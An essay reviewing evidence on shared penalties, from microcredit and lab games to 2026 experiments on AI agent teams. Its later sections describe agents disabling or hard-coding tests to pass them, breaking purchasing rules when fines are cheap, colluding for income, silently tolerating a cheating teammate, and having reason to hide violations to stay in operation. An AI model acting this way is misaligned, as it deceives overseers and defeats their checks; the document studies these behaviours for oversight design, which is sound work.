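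A later account of the trial, VoxDev's *By allowing risk sharing, joint-liability lending can foster entrepreneurship among microcredit borrowers*, puts more emphasis on insurance. A woman may be willing to start a business because she knows the others will help repay her loan if it fails. This suits a lender that wants more businesses, but it is a drawback in a scheme meant to prevent violations, because a member who expects the others to absorb the consequences has less reason to be careful.

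### When a group is too close, or gives up together

In *Using Repayment Data to Test Across Models of Joint Liability Lending*, Ahlin and Townsend (2006) found that borrowing groups in Thailand repaid less well when their members shared more with each other. Close relationships might be expected to improve repayment, since friends can easily watch each other and have a lot to lose from a quarrel. Groups repaid better in villages where the whole village was more likely to refuse credit to a defaulter.

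Their explanation is that members who cooperate easily can also agree to be lenient with each other. In some of the models they tested, people who can make binding agreements use them to rule out harsh punishments, which weakens the threat that kept everyone repaying. A group of near-strangers has no such agreement and may repay more because its members punish each other more harshly, so members can be miserable even when repayment is high.

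All of these Thai groups had shared liability, so the data can't show whether individual liability would have done better. The results are also correlations. Groups that share a lot may do so because their members are poor or have had bad harvests, although Ahlin and Townsend control for other group characteristics. The result doesn't really contradict the one from Leyte, where women with strong ties kept paying after the bank dropped shared liability. A woman may repay to protect her standing among friends and still be unwilling to punish one of them.

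Joint liability can also fail when the debts of others become too heavy, as Besley and Coate predicted. Giné and Karlan describe a natural experiment in India in which a Muslim organisation issued a fatwa that forced Muslim borrowers to default. People who had loans through several groups tended to default on those from groups with more Muslims, where they would have had to cover more missing payments. In 80 per cent of the groups, members repaid either everything or nothing, but this was true of only 20 per cent of neighbourhoods. This suggests that the liability rule mattered, not just the mood in the neighbourhood.

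### Why the lenders' results differ

| Study | Change in liability | What else differed | Effect on repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giné and Karlan, Leyte | Removed from existing groups | Group savings became individual savings | None measurable |
| Giné and Karlan, new areas | Varied between villages | The bank opened fewer centres without full shared liability | None measurable |
| Carpena and colleagues | Added for existing borrowers | A leader collected payments; loans and interest rose | 11.2 points fewer missed payments |
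| Attanasio and colleagues | Varied between villages | Individual borrowers pledged much more collateral | No significant difference |

The most likely explanation is that shared liability has the greatest effect where little else makes people repay. The women on Leyte had to face their neighbours every week, and the individual borrowers in Mongolia could lose their collateral. Saath's individual borrowers faced neither pressure. This is only a reasonable guess, because it rests on a comparison of three lenders in three countries.

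All three lenders also used the prospect of another loan to encourage repayment. Giné and Karlan cite work by Emily Breza on a mass default in southern India, after which the lender suspended shared liability. Borrowers were more likely to resume paying if the other members of their group were close to getting a new loan. Those members stood to gain from the others' repayments even without a formal rule, and probably told them so. A study that removes shared liability but keeps the prospect of another loan therefore removes only part of the pressure.

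### A contest with a chance to cheat

In *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*, Wu and Bayer (2025) studied a penalty for deliberate cheating, which resembles the coding agent disabling a test more than a missed repayment does. They were interested in cases such as doping, where a coach may push an athlete to cheat and then let the athlete take the punishment.

In their game, two teams compete for shares of a 90-point prize. Each team has a contestant, who makes a costly effort and gets two thirds of the team's winnings, and a manager, who makes no effort and gets the remaining third. Both say whether they want the team to cheat, and the computer follows one of their answers at random. Cheating makes the contestant's effort twice as effective. An audit catches a cheating team a quarter of the time.

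The contestant pays the whole fine under individual liability, but only two thirds of it under shared liability, where the manager pays the other third. Because the total fine is the same, splitting it makes cheating cheaper for the contestant.

If both contestants choose their best level of effort, cheating raises a team's share of the prize by one sixth, or 15 points, whatever the other team does. The manager gets 5 of those points and, under individual liability, pays no fine. Under shared liability, the manager pays a third of the fine a quarter of the time, or a twelfth of it on average. Cheating is therefore a bad deal for the manager when the fine is above 60. A fine of 65 costs the manager an average of 5.4 points, while a fine of 55 costs only 4.6.

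After subtracting the cost of effort, the contestant gains 11.7 points from cheating if the other team is clean and 8.3 if it also cheats. A contestant who has to pay the whole fine loses 16.3 or 13.8 points on average, depending on the size of the fine, and so should never want to cheat. One who pays two thirds of it loses 10.8 or 9.2, and so comes out ahead by cheating if the other team is likely enough to be clean.

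With the high fine, shared liability should therefore stop the managers from cheating but lead some of the contestants to start, reducing cheating overall from 50 to 25 per cent. With the low fine, it should lead some of the contestants to start cheating without stopping any of the managers, raising cheating from 50 to 75 per cent.

Wu and Bayer tested this with 248 participants at the University of Adelaide. Each participant kept the same role, partner and opponents for 20 rounds. The table shows how often they wanted to cheat.

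| Rule and fine | Predicted, overall | Observed, overall | Contestants | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, 65 | 50% | 61.0% | 41.7% | 80.3% |
| Shared, 65 | 25% | 53.0% | 50.0% | 56.0% |
| Individual, 55 | 50% | 62.4% | 44.6% | 80.1% |
| Shared, 55 | 75% | 62.1% | 62.3% | 62.0% |

With the high fine, shared liability reduced cheating by 8 points, about a third of the predicted drop. In the first ten rounds, managers cheated less but contestants cheated more, and the two changes cancelled out. In the last ten, cheating fell by an estimated 10.9 points, but the p-value of 0.073 was just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. In about 35 per cent of cases in these later rounds, though, neither member of the team wanted to cheat, which was significantly more often than in any of the other three conditions.

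The predicted rise under the low fine didn't appear. In the later rounds, the two rules differed by 0.3 points. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 12 points, so a rise of 25 points would have shown up, but a rise of 5 might not have. Wu and Bayer then tried a fine of 40, at which shared liability was predicted to raise cheating from 50 to 100 per cent. They observed 58 per cent under individual liability and 63 per cent under shared liability, which was not a statistically significant difference.

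The theory's predictions were wrong mainly about the managers. With a fine of 55 or 40, a manager who paid a third of it still gained from cheating on average. Even so, shared liability cut the managers' cheating from 80 to 62 per cent when the fine was 55 and from 86 to 74 per cent when it was 40. The managers seem to have cared more about having to pay something than about the exact amount. An AI agent that correctly calculates its expected gain from cheating may not react this way.

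The experiment tests shared liability but not mutual monitoring. Participants learned what their partner had wanted only after the choice was final, and they couldn't overrule it, so a manager who stopped voting for cheating was changing their own conduct. The experiment is good evidence for penalising those who have a say in a violation, such as an orchestrator that tells a coding agent to get the tests passing by any means. It is weaker evidence for penalising colleagues who only work alongside the violator.

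Wu and Bayer didn't test charging both members the full fine. By the same calculation, a fine of 65 each would cost each of them 16.3 on average, more than either could gain, so neither should want to cheat. The result may have been weak partly because each contestant paid less than the full fine.

### Other games in the laboratory

In Chapkovski's game, where collective sanctions didn't work overall, players controlled only their own payments and had nothing like a manager's vote. Someone who had invested enough could still lose money because of somebody else.

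Attanasio and colleagues summarise two sets of investment games in which the players had more influence. In games at a market in Peru, shared liability led people to take more risks when they knew what their partners were investing in. But when players could choose their partners, shared liability strongly reduced risk-taking, because cautious players sought each other out. In similar games with microcredit clients, Greg Fischer also found that people took more risks under shared liability, because they relied on their partners to bail them out. This changed when each player needed the partners' approval before starting a project.

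Approval made a difference because the partners could act before the money was gone. The equivalent in the coding team would be a rule that another agent must approve the payment code before it goes into the shop. This rule might prevent many disabled tests even without a shared penalty, but the penalty gives the approving agent a reason to check the code before approving it.

People also punish each other without any shared penalty. In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players pay to reduce the earnings of others in their group. Many did so, although they would never meet the same people again, and contributions to the group's project rose. Later experiments in 16 cities found that in some places players also punished those who had contributed most. These games provide evidence about whether people will enforce a norm at their own expense and whether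 they punish the right people, but they don't show what a shared penalty adds.

### Tithings and Athenian families

States relied on shared liability long before anyone ran experiments on it. Under a system called frankpledge, most men over twelve in much of medieval England had to belong to a tithing, a group of about ten who answered for each other. If a member fled after being accused of a crime, the others had to produce him or pay a fine.

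The tithing was fined for failing to hand over the suspect, not for the crime itself, so its members could usually avoid the fine by giving him up. In the coding team, by contrast, reporting the culprit triggers the penalty. The heads of the tithings also had to report local offences to a court, which could fine them if they concealed any.

It's hard to tell how well this worked. Court rolls contain many fines on tithings that had let a suspect get away, which shows that the courts enforced the rule and that it often failed to secure the suspect. But if a tithing talked one of its members out of a theft, the rolls wouldn't record it. Parts of northern England never had frankpledge, but they differed from the south in so many other ways that comparing crime in the two would reveal little about its effect. The system's long survival doesn't prove much either, since the fines brought in income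 for the crown and local lords.

In classical Athens, the penalty for some offences extended to the offender's family. A man who owed money to the state lost his political rights until he paid, and his heirs inherited the debt and the loss of rights. After a failed oligarchic coup in 411 BC, the Athenians executed the politicians Antiphon and Archeptolemus for treason and took away their descendants' citizen rights.

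The surviving laws and courtroom speeches are reasonable evidence that Athenians meant such sanctions to deter, as Lanni argues, but nobody can know how many acts of treason they prevented. Even that number would be weak evidence about mutual monitoring, since the threat works through a father's concern for his children.

The Athenians sometimes punished colleagues together too. In 406 BC, the assembly condemned eight generals in a single vote for failing to rescue shipwrecked sailors after the battle of Arginusae, without judging each general's fault separately. Six of them were executed. Xenophon, a contemporary, writes that the Athenians soon regretted it.

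### What the successes and failures had in common

Where shared liability helped, the people who paid could usually do something about the violation. Wu and Bayer's managers had an even chance of deciding whether it happened, Fischer's players could refuse a project, and the borrowers in Ahmedabad had a leader who collected the money. The authority also enforced the rule. Saath's officers called the group together when a payment was missing. The guarantors of its old loans had little to fear.

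In these cases, the new rule also added a penalty that individual liability lacked. Under individual liability, Wu and Bayer's managers could vote for cheating without losing anything, and Saath's borrowers could skip a payment without losing their savings. At the Green Bank on Leyte, individual liability already included such a penalty, so shared liability increased monitoring but did not measurably increase repayment. An operator whose software already detects every disabled test and traces it to the right agent is in much the same position as the Green Bank.

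The harmful cases have less in common, but in all of them the shared penalty left members with an option that suited them better than keeping their partners in line. The Indian borrowers stopped paying because their own share could no longer save the group from default. The investors in the games gambled because somebody else would cover their losses, and the close-knit Thai groups may have repaid less because their members did not punish each other. A larger penalty would not necessarily have removed the better option, since the Indian borrowers defaulted because they were liable for a larger share of other people's debts.

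## What could a shared penalty mean to an AI agent?

The women on Leyte could lose their savings, credit and reputations, but a coding agent has no savings and may not remember the agents it works with tomorrow. Its operator or developer can still impose something like a penalty by lowering its reward during training, telling it that a violation will lose it points, or taking away its permissions, funds or place in the system. Whether this gives the agent a reason to watch the others depends on how the penalty comes to affect its behaviour.

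### A lower reward during training

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt a task many times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. A penalty is a lower score. It can change the agent's behavior even if the agent doesn't fear it or know about it, and the change lasts after the scoring stops. In Levinson's argument, by contrast, people act on the prospect of a penalty.

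The simplest way to train several agents together is to give them all the same score. This shared reward is the training version of shared liability, since one agent's violation lowers everybody's score. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, explain that the common score doesn't identify which agent's message helped or harmed the result. An agent with good teammates scores well whatever it does, so training can reinforce useless or harmful habits. If five agents contribute equally and independently to the variation in the score, each agent's own acts account for only a fifth of it.

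Some agents therefore learn to do very little. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes these "lazy agents" as a persistent problem in both older multi-agent systems and those built on language models. Lazy agents free-ride because skipping checks happened to coincide with good scores, not because they calculated that another agent would step in, as players in the volunteer's dilemma do.

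The usual remedy is counterfactual credit, which is the team's result minus the result it would have had without the agent's contribution. Foerster and colleagues used the idea in 2018, before there were language-model agents. Suppose one agent writes the payment code and another reviews it. The team scores 10 if the program is released with every test working and −10 if it is released with a disabled test.

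| What happens | Shared reward for each agent | Result without the reviewer | Reviewer's counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer does honest work, reviewer does nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Writer disables the test, reviewer repairs the damage | 10 | −10 | 20 |
| Writer disables the test, reviewer does nothing | −10 | −10 | 0 |

Under shared reward, the reviewer gets 10 for doing nothing when the writer is honest, the same as for catching a violation. The writer also gets 10 after disabling a test if someone else restores it. Counterfactual credit rewards the reviewer only when the review changes the outcome.

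But it also spares the reviewer a penalty when both agents fail, because removing an agent that did nothing changes nothing. Shared liability is supposed to penalise this reviewer, so the developer has to compare its idleness with what it could have done instead. A review would have brought the team 10, so idleness earns −10 − 10 = −20. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) calls this comparison with the alternative actions the standard answer in reinforcement learning. The choice matters a lot for mutual monitoring, because comparing with the agent's removal teaches agents to do no damage themselves, while comparing with its alternative actions teaches them to prevent damage by others.

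Li and colleagues tested the simpler comparison on pairs of small models solving mathematics problems. One model, the Thinker, wrote out reasoning, and the other, the Solver, gave the answer. To measure the Thinker's contribution, they had the Solver answer alone. On the main test, counterfactual credit raised accuracy by 1 to 2.2 percentage points over shared reward for all four models. On a smaller set of contest problems, the difference ranged from 15 points better to 12.5 points worse. Counterfactual credit also used more computation than shared reward. The models had no rules to break, so this is evidence about assigning credit for good work, not about preventing violations.

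*The Trace Is the State* proposes a more exact method. Agents in a team work by reading and writing a shared text, so a developer can go back to the moment before a message, replace that message, and run the rest again. Researchers can't rerun events in a village to find out whether a neighbour's warning would have prevented a default. The method should work best when the saved text contains everything the agents respond to, which it won't if they have been using a live website.

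A developer that has the resources for such reruns has little need for a shared penalty in training, because it can penalise the writer for disabling the test and, separately, the reviewer for not checking the work.

### A fine in the prompt

After a model's training ends, deducting a point doesn't change the model. The penalty is then a sentence in the agent's instructions, and it works only if the agent acts differently after reading it.

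Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested this on twelve models, ten of them with downloadable weights. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant, and a regulation required purchases over $1,000 to come from environmentally certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and didn't mention a fine, ten of the twelve models always complied.

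Okamoto and colleagues then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 per cent for Gemma 4 31B, while five models still complied every time. With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, Gemini returned to 100 per cent. (Each figure rests on at most 25 trials, so it could be off by about 10 points either way.)

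Gemini's response to the two fines is what deterrence theory predicts, since the small fine costs less on average than the certified supplier. The theory doesn't explain why the model complied when there was no fine at all. Apparently it treated the regulation as binding until it learned what the fine was for breaking it. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents picked up their children later after the centres introduced a fine for lateness. They recommend leaving the amount of the penalty out of the instructions for models of this type.

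That complicates shared liability, which is supposed to work because members know what they could lose. Suppose an operator tells five coding agents that each will lose 5 points if any of them disables a test. The payment agent may take this to mean that it can disable a test as long as it accepts the loss. The penalty might still give the other four a reason to check for disabled tests, but the operator could also just instruct them to check.

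Such an instruction is often not enough for people, because they may shirk when nobody is looking, but with language models it may work better than an incentive. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as policies or numbers of lives saved, and found that each model's choices fitted a consistent ranking. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work was judged the best. Blind judges preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome in 51.2 per cent of cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. When they instead urged the models to make an effort, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8 per cent of the time.

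*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a test of a threatened loss of money. For a small model, Mistral 7B, the threat raised self-reported motivation from 81 to 89 but had no significant effect on performance. An agent's own report is therefore a poor guide to whether a penalty matters to it.

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) tested more recent models, including some from the GPT-6 family, as financial auditors under pressure to change their judgement. Adding a career inducement to the message never made them give in more. When a chief financial officer hinted at consequences for their employment, the closed models almost always identified the hint as a threat and usually escalated the matter. So they understood the threat but didn't treat it as a reason to yield. This is good behaviour in an auditor, but it suggests that operators can't assume a threatened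 loss will change an agent's behaviour just because the agent understands the threat.

Learning what happened to a peer can have a large effect on an agent's compliance. In the purchasing experiment, with the small fine and a more neutral wording of the rule, news that a peer had been fined raised compliance from 8 to 92 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12 to 80 per cent for Gemini. News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance by 28 percentage points for Grok and 41 for Nemotron 3 Super. Every member would learn of a penalty on the whole team, but an operator could get the same effect by penalising only the violator and telling the others.

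### Agents that share a loss

None of these experiments penalized one agent for another's act. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, came closer by having pairs of agents share gains and losses. Each agent chose one of nine places to look for food, and the more rewarding places carried a higher risk of attack by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of their two choices and split the result equally. After each round, both agents divided the credit or blame between themselves and their partner. Okada and colleagues gave 800 Llama 3.3 70B agents different attitudes to risk and compared them with 764 people who had played the same game.

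Like people, the agents moved towards their partner's preferred level of risk. They also claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, though this bias was weaker than in people. People who gave more weight to their partner's outcome showed less of the bias (a correlation of −0.25). Among the agents, the correlation was −0.15, and it shrank to an insignificant −0.04 after allowing for how far apart the partners' choices were. How an agent assigned responsibility therefore barely predicted how far it would compromise.

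If this holds for other models, an operator shouldn't be reassured when an agent accepts its share of the blame for a disabled test. Even if the agent is sincere, in whatever sense applies to a language model, accepting blame may not affect whether it reads the code next time.

The experiment also bears on the idea that an agent might refrain from breaking a rule to spare its colleagues a penalty. Okada and colleagues estimated how much weight each player gave to the partner's outcome. The estimates averaged 0.21 for agents and 0.34 for people, and were zero or below for 42 per cent of the agents. Concern for others would not restrain those agents under a shared penalty. However, the experiment tested only one fairly old model, and the losses came from risky choices that broke no rule.

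### Deposits that an agent can lose

Some designers give agents something to lose by requiring a deposit, which an agent forfeits if it breaks a rule. On blockchains, the shared public ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, this is called staking and slashing.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Breaking the Secret*, using a simulation with ten language-model agents that earned 100 for each task. Groups of two to five could collude, for example by leaving tasks to each other to shut out the rest. An agent that reported its group collected the other members' deposits. With no deposit, the collusion rate was 100 per cent. In the runs with the least randomness, it fell to zero at a deposit of 1,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2,000 for DeepSeek V3.2.

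So a deposit can change what language-model agents do, at least when their task is to earn money. But the deposits worked partly by serving as a prize for informers. When Liu and colleagues removed that prize, collusion was higher at every deposit size, and DeepSeek's collusion rate rose again at very large deposits, reaching 53 per cent at 4,000. A simple theory of deterrence doesn't explain this rebound. The experiment also penalised only the agents that colluded, so it doesn't test shared liability for innocent colleagues.

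*AME* (2026) simulated 100 agents that learned from their payoffs over 500 rounds. With deposits and a 10 per cent chance of an audit, 89 per cent of them ended up honest. Auditing everything and taking the full deposit raised this to 98.8 per cent, at ten times the cost. Designers build such agents to respond to money, so the result is mainly evidence about the trade-off between auditing and deposits.

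The less likely a violation is to be caught, the larger the deposit must be to deter it. If a violation gains an agent 1,000, the deposit must exceed 2,000 when the operator catches half of all violations, and 10,000 when it catches one in ten. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of agents, estimates that having several agents repeat a task would expose between 33 and 67 per cent of subtle manipulations, where the output has the right form but the wrong meaning. If colluding agents make up a majority of the checkers, the chance of detection falls to zero, and no deposit is large enough.

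*Adversarial procurement in blockchains* (2026) presents a mathematical model of deposits that really are shared. A buyer pays several suppliers to produce the same computation, and an attacker may corrupt some of them. The buyer can make every supplier's loss depend on what the attacker does, which makes the deposits a powerful protection. The paper concedes that honest suppliers may then be less willing to put up money they can lose after doing their own job properly, and it considers the scheme practical only if the stakes are small enough. Similarly, centres on Leyte attracted more new clients without shared liability. A company could also decline to lend its coding agent to a team, although the agent itself can't refuse to join.

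### Losing permissions

An operator can also penalise an agent by restricting what it may do. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* suggests disabling its communication channels, removing its access to shared memory or revoking its tools. A platform could also exclude the agent in stages, first confining it to low-value work under closer scrutiny, then suspending it for a fixed period, and finally banning it permanently. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) adds a deposit of computing time, which the agent would forfeit when it drops to a lower tier of permissions. The paper leaves the details of enforcement to future work.

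Such restrictions can contain a violator without deterring it, but containment doesn't justify restricting the rest of the group. If a fifth coding agent disables a test, restricting the four honest ones prevents no further damage by the fifth, and the operator loses the four agents' work. The only possible gain is deterrence, the effect with the weakest evidence.

A shared restriction can also defeat its purpose by stopping the agents from checking each other's work. If the operator revokes the whole team's access to the payment code, none of the agents can check it. The operator would do better to take away the team's right to release code without approval and leave its right to read the code.

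### Should agents have something to lose?

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) doubts that penalties designed for people would work on AI agents. Incentives work by appealing to self-interest, and an AI agent doesn't value money or personal freedom by default, so it is unclear how a fine or confinement could deter one. Kolt quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's claim that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize."

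Developers could try to give agents such values, but Kolt argues that this might backfire. An agent that cares about its own funds has a conflict of interest whenever it handles someone else's. An agent that values its freedom has a reason to resist being shut down, which is one of the main ways to stop it from doing harm. The simulation by Liu and colleagues illustrates the first danger. Its agents colluded to increase their own incomes, and the deposit was then needed to counteract the incentive those incomes had created.

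A shared penalty adds to the danger. If an agent values staying in operation and can be removed for a colleague's violation, it has a reason to hide that violation from the operator, even if it had no part in it.

Kolt also points out that AI agents often do harm because they are incompetent, not disloyal. No penalty will deter a payment agent that doesn't understand what the test was for. Unlike individual liability, shared liability can still work in this case if the agent's colleagues understand the test and respond to the penalty.

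There are several replies to the main argument, some of which Kolt cites. Corporations can't go to prison either, but the law still tries to deter them. The companies that make AI systems care about their reputations and could train their agents to take that into account. A penalty in training also doesn't require the agent to own or want anything.

The purchasing experiment suggests that an agent trying to save its operator money can respond to a penalty on the operator without having any money of its own. The fines in the experiment would have fallen on the company, not on the agent, and several models still weighed them against the price of the goods. Kolt's dilemma is therefore weaker for agents that work on someone else's account than for agents that hold their own funds. But some of the agents still chose a violation when it was cheaper for the company than compliance.

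### Shedding a bad record

A lasting penalty, such as a low trust score or a ban, has to stay attached to the agent it punishes. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* gives the example of a sanctioned "Model A" whose developer changes one per cent of its parameters and releases it as "Model A.1" with a clean record. Operators can also copy an agent, or restart it under another name, with almost no effort, and nobody has settled how much an agent has to change before it counts as a new one.

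Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model when a good record is enough to keep an agent honest. An agent that cheats gains something at once, but it loses the future business its record would have brought and has to pay to start again. Suppose an established agent earns 100 a month more than a newcomer, and a newcomer closes the gap steadily over ten months. Starting again then costs about 500 in lost business, plus perhaps 20 for a new identity. If the agent can take 800 that clients have entrusted to it, cheating is profitable. A deposit of 300, forfeited if the agent cheats, would raise its loss to about 820 and make cheating unprofitable.

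In this model, clients entrust more to an agent with a good reputation, which gives the agent more to lose by cheating but also more to gain from it. Deposits help, but they also make honest work more expensive, which can reduce honest agents' effort. The model is purely theoretical and covers only agents that are liable for their own conduct alone. Shared liability also raises the question of whether a penalised team keeps its old record if it disbands and re-forms with one new member.

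If the payment agent disabled the test because of a habit of the underlying model, its four colleagues may be copies with the same habit, so barring only the agent that acted would leave the habit in the team. The better reason to replace or retrain all five is that they are all likely to do the same thing, even though this would look like collective punishment.

One answer to the identity problem is to attach the record to someone harder to replace. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering every agent to an identified person or company, checking the agent's authority each time it acts, and making that authority revocable. Organisations would admit only registered agents. A developer could still turn Model A into Model A.1, but both would be registered to the same company.

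Another option is to take the deposit from the company that provides the agent. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the provider promises that its agent will keep certain rules, such as never emailing anyone outside an approved list, and sets money aside. A user who suspects a violation can have an independent verifier check the agent's records. If the verifier confirms the violation, the provider's money goes to the user. The user also wins if the provider can't produce intact records in time, so tampering with them doesn't help the provider.

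In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained one. The detection rate rose to 79.8 per cent when the agents' software kept more structured records of what users had authorised. The system raised a false alarm in about 7 per cent of cases. These figures don't measure whether providers would respond to detection by building better-behaved agents.

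False alarms matter more when a penalty is shared. If each of five honest agents has an independent 7 per cent chance of a false alarm on each job, there will be at least one false alarm in about 30 per cent of jobs (1 − 0.93⁵), and all five will be penalised each time.

Penalizing the company solves the identity problem, but it moves the incentive to prevent violations from the agents to the company. The company may respond by changing the model, restricting the model's tools or hiring human reviewers. Its agents will watch each other only if the company trains or instructs them to, or if they take its losses into account on their own.

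## Do AI agents check each other, or leave it to someone else?

Most experiments on whether AI agents check each other's work involve no penalty. They still matter for shared liability because they show how much agents check without a penalty and what prevents them from checking.

### One manager and eight coders

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming job to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. The program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a patient discharged with sepsis would die. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost per patient at $1,000 or less.

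No program could meet both goals. The test set contained 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost per patient would be (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445. The agents had to decide which goal to miss. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that their program caught.

In each team, a manager split the job into eight modules and gave each to a coder. The coders shared a workspace but couldn't message each other. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each setup about 30 times with each of five of Anthropic's Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, teams scored on average about 59 percentage points lower on safety than the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6. For the two weaker models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6, it was only 5 points and 1 point.

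They then tried several ways of closing the gap. In one, they told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any safety problem it saw, no matter whose module it came from. In another, a coder couldn't finish a module until a reviewer had approved it. The reviewers were extra agents, the other coders or the manager, and in some versions they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. None of this reliably closed the gap.

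It worked better when the manager appointed one of the eight coders as safety lead, responsible for making sure the finished program met the safety goal and authorized to edit any file. In the most reliable version, the manager also wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work. The table shows how many points each arrangement scored above the plain team.

| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Specification only | Safety lead only | Lead and specification |
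|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59 | +54 | +54 | +79 | +84 |
| Opus 4.7 | +36 | +16 | +16 | +23 | +29 |
| Opus 4.6 | +35 | −3 | +7 | +38 | +36 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +1 | 0 | +5 | +16 | +19 |
| Opus 4.1 | +5 | +6 | +11 | −1 | +11 |

Part of the gain comes from caution, since a program can always catch more cases by treating more patients at a higher cost. With Mythos Preview, teams with a safety lead scored about 20 points higher than the single agent, so the lead did more than restore the choice one agent would have made.

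The theory of free-riding suggests naming one agent as the reviewer, but in these results, reviewers who could only approve a module or ask for changes didn't help much, even when their instructions mentioned the whole system. The safety lead, by contrast, was responsible for the finished program and could change any part of it.

Srinivasan and colleagues assigned responsibility only by instruction, and no agent stood to lose anything if the program missed sepsis cases. Telling every coder that it was responsible for the whole system, which is like shared liability without a penalty, did little. A penalty might have given the coders a reason to act on the instruction, but the experiment didn't test this.

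### Why nobody stepped in

The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, where a group member doesn't prevent a harm it would prevent alone. They had a language model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Any of the nine agents on a team could have done each of these things, but Mythos Preview teams tested the complete program less often than the single agent did, discovered the missed cases less often, and were less likely to try to fix the problem once they had.

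These three steps account for most of the gap. Averaged over the five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. The difference shrinks to 18 points after allowing for whether anyone tested the program, to 17 after also allowing for discovery, and to 4 after also allowing for attempts to fix it. (An agent can only fix a problem that it has found, so the figures don't show which step matters most.)

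This is a correlation, because Srinivasan and colleagues didn't control which teams tested or fixed their programs. The model that read the transcripts was also given each program's score, which may have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

On a second task, diffusion of responsibility explains much less. The agents had to build a program that recommends 50 news articles. It was supposed to avoid misinformation and attract many views, but most of the popular articles were misinformation. Four of the models had gaps of 12 to 17 points between the team and the single agent. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, though it had the largest on the sepsis task. Testing, discovery and fixing accounted for 16 per cent of the average gap, compared with 84 per cent on the sepsis task. A safety lead alone added 1.5 points on average, while a lead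 with a specification added 8.5 points of the 12.4-point gap.

In the third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored lower on ethics than the single agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' score above the single agent's. Overall, appointing a lead seems worth trying, but an operator can't tell from one task how well it will work on another.

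Agents may leave a problem alone for different reasons. In the volunteer's dilemma, each one counts on another to do the checking. Srinivasan and colleagues describe coders that simply kept to their own modules, which is sensible for agents trained to follow instructions closely. A shared penalty gives an agent more reason to check if it is already weighing whether to, but may do little for an agent that treats the other modules as outside its job. Widening the job wasn't always enough either, even for coders that had personal responsibility for the whole system and permission to fix anything.

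An agent can also work out the right answer and then not give it. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave models problems along with a wrong answer that other models supposedly supported. With two simulated colleagues, GPT-5.4's accuracy on a set of software problems fell from 100 to 23 per cent. In one setup, the reasoning was valid in 68 per cent of cases but the answer was right in only 23 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't give in at all. The experiment measured conformity rather than whether agents check each other's work, but a monitor that drops its own findings to agree with the majority is not much use.

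### Do agents object when a teammate cheats?

In the sepsis task, a coder who kept to its own module broke no rule. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) studied agents whose teammate openly admitted to cheating. Each of the 420 teams had three agents running on one of seven models and a fourth member that followed a script. Every agent had a small coding task with five tests, one of which contradicted the task's instructions, so honest code couldn't pass them all.

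In a third of the teams, chosen at random, the scripted member said that it had written the expected answer into its code to pass the faulty test, and that everyone did this. In another third, it said it had left the test failing and explained why in its report. In the rest, it said nothing.

Agents hardly ever objected to the cheating. In the 140 teams with a cheating teammate, 332 of the 420 agents read its message, but agents in only 9 teams posted anything in the team chat. Two of these agents, both running on Claude Opus 5.5, urged the teammate to tell its user. However, Ozer and colleagues had instructed all the agents to work alone and not to discuss their tasks, so some may have stayed silent because they were following instructions.

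More agents told the user, with about 30 per cent mentioning the teammate's cheating in their final report. The rate was between 87 and 97 per cent for the two Claude models and at most 20 per cent for the other five. Telling half of the teams that a human auditor would read the chat made no clear difference to reporting, but it roughly doubled the share of agents that posted about their own tasks, from 3.2 to 6.3 per cent. Most of these posts pointed out the faulty test, so the agents may have seen the auditor as someone to report problems to.

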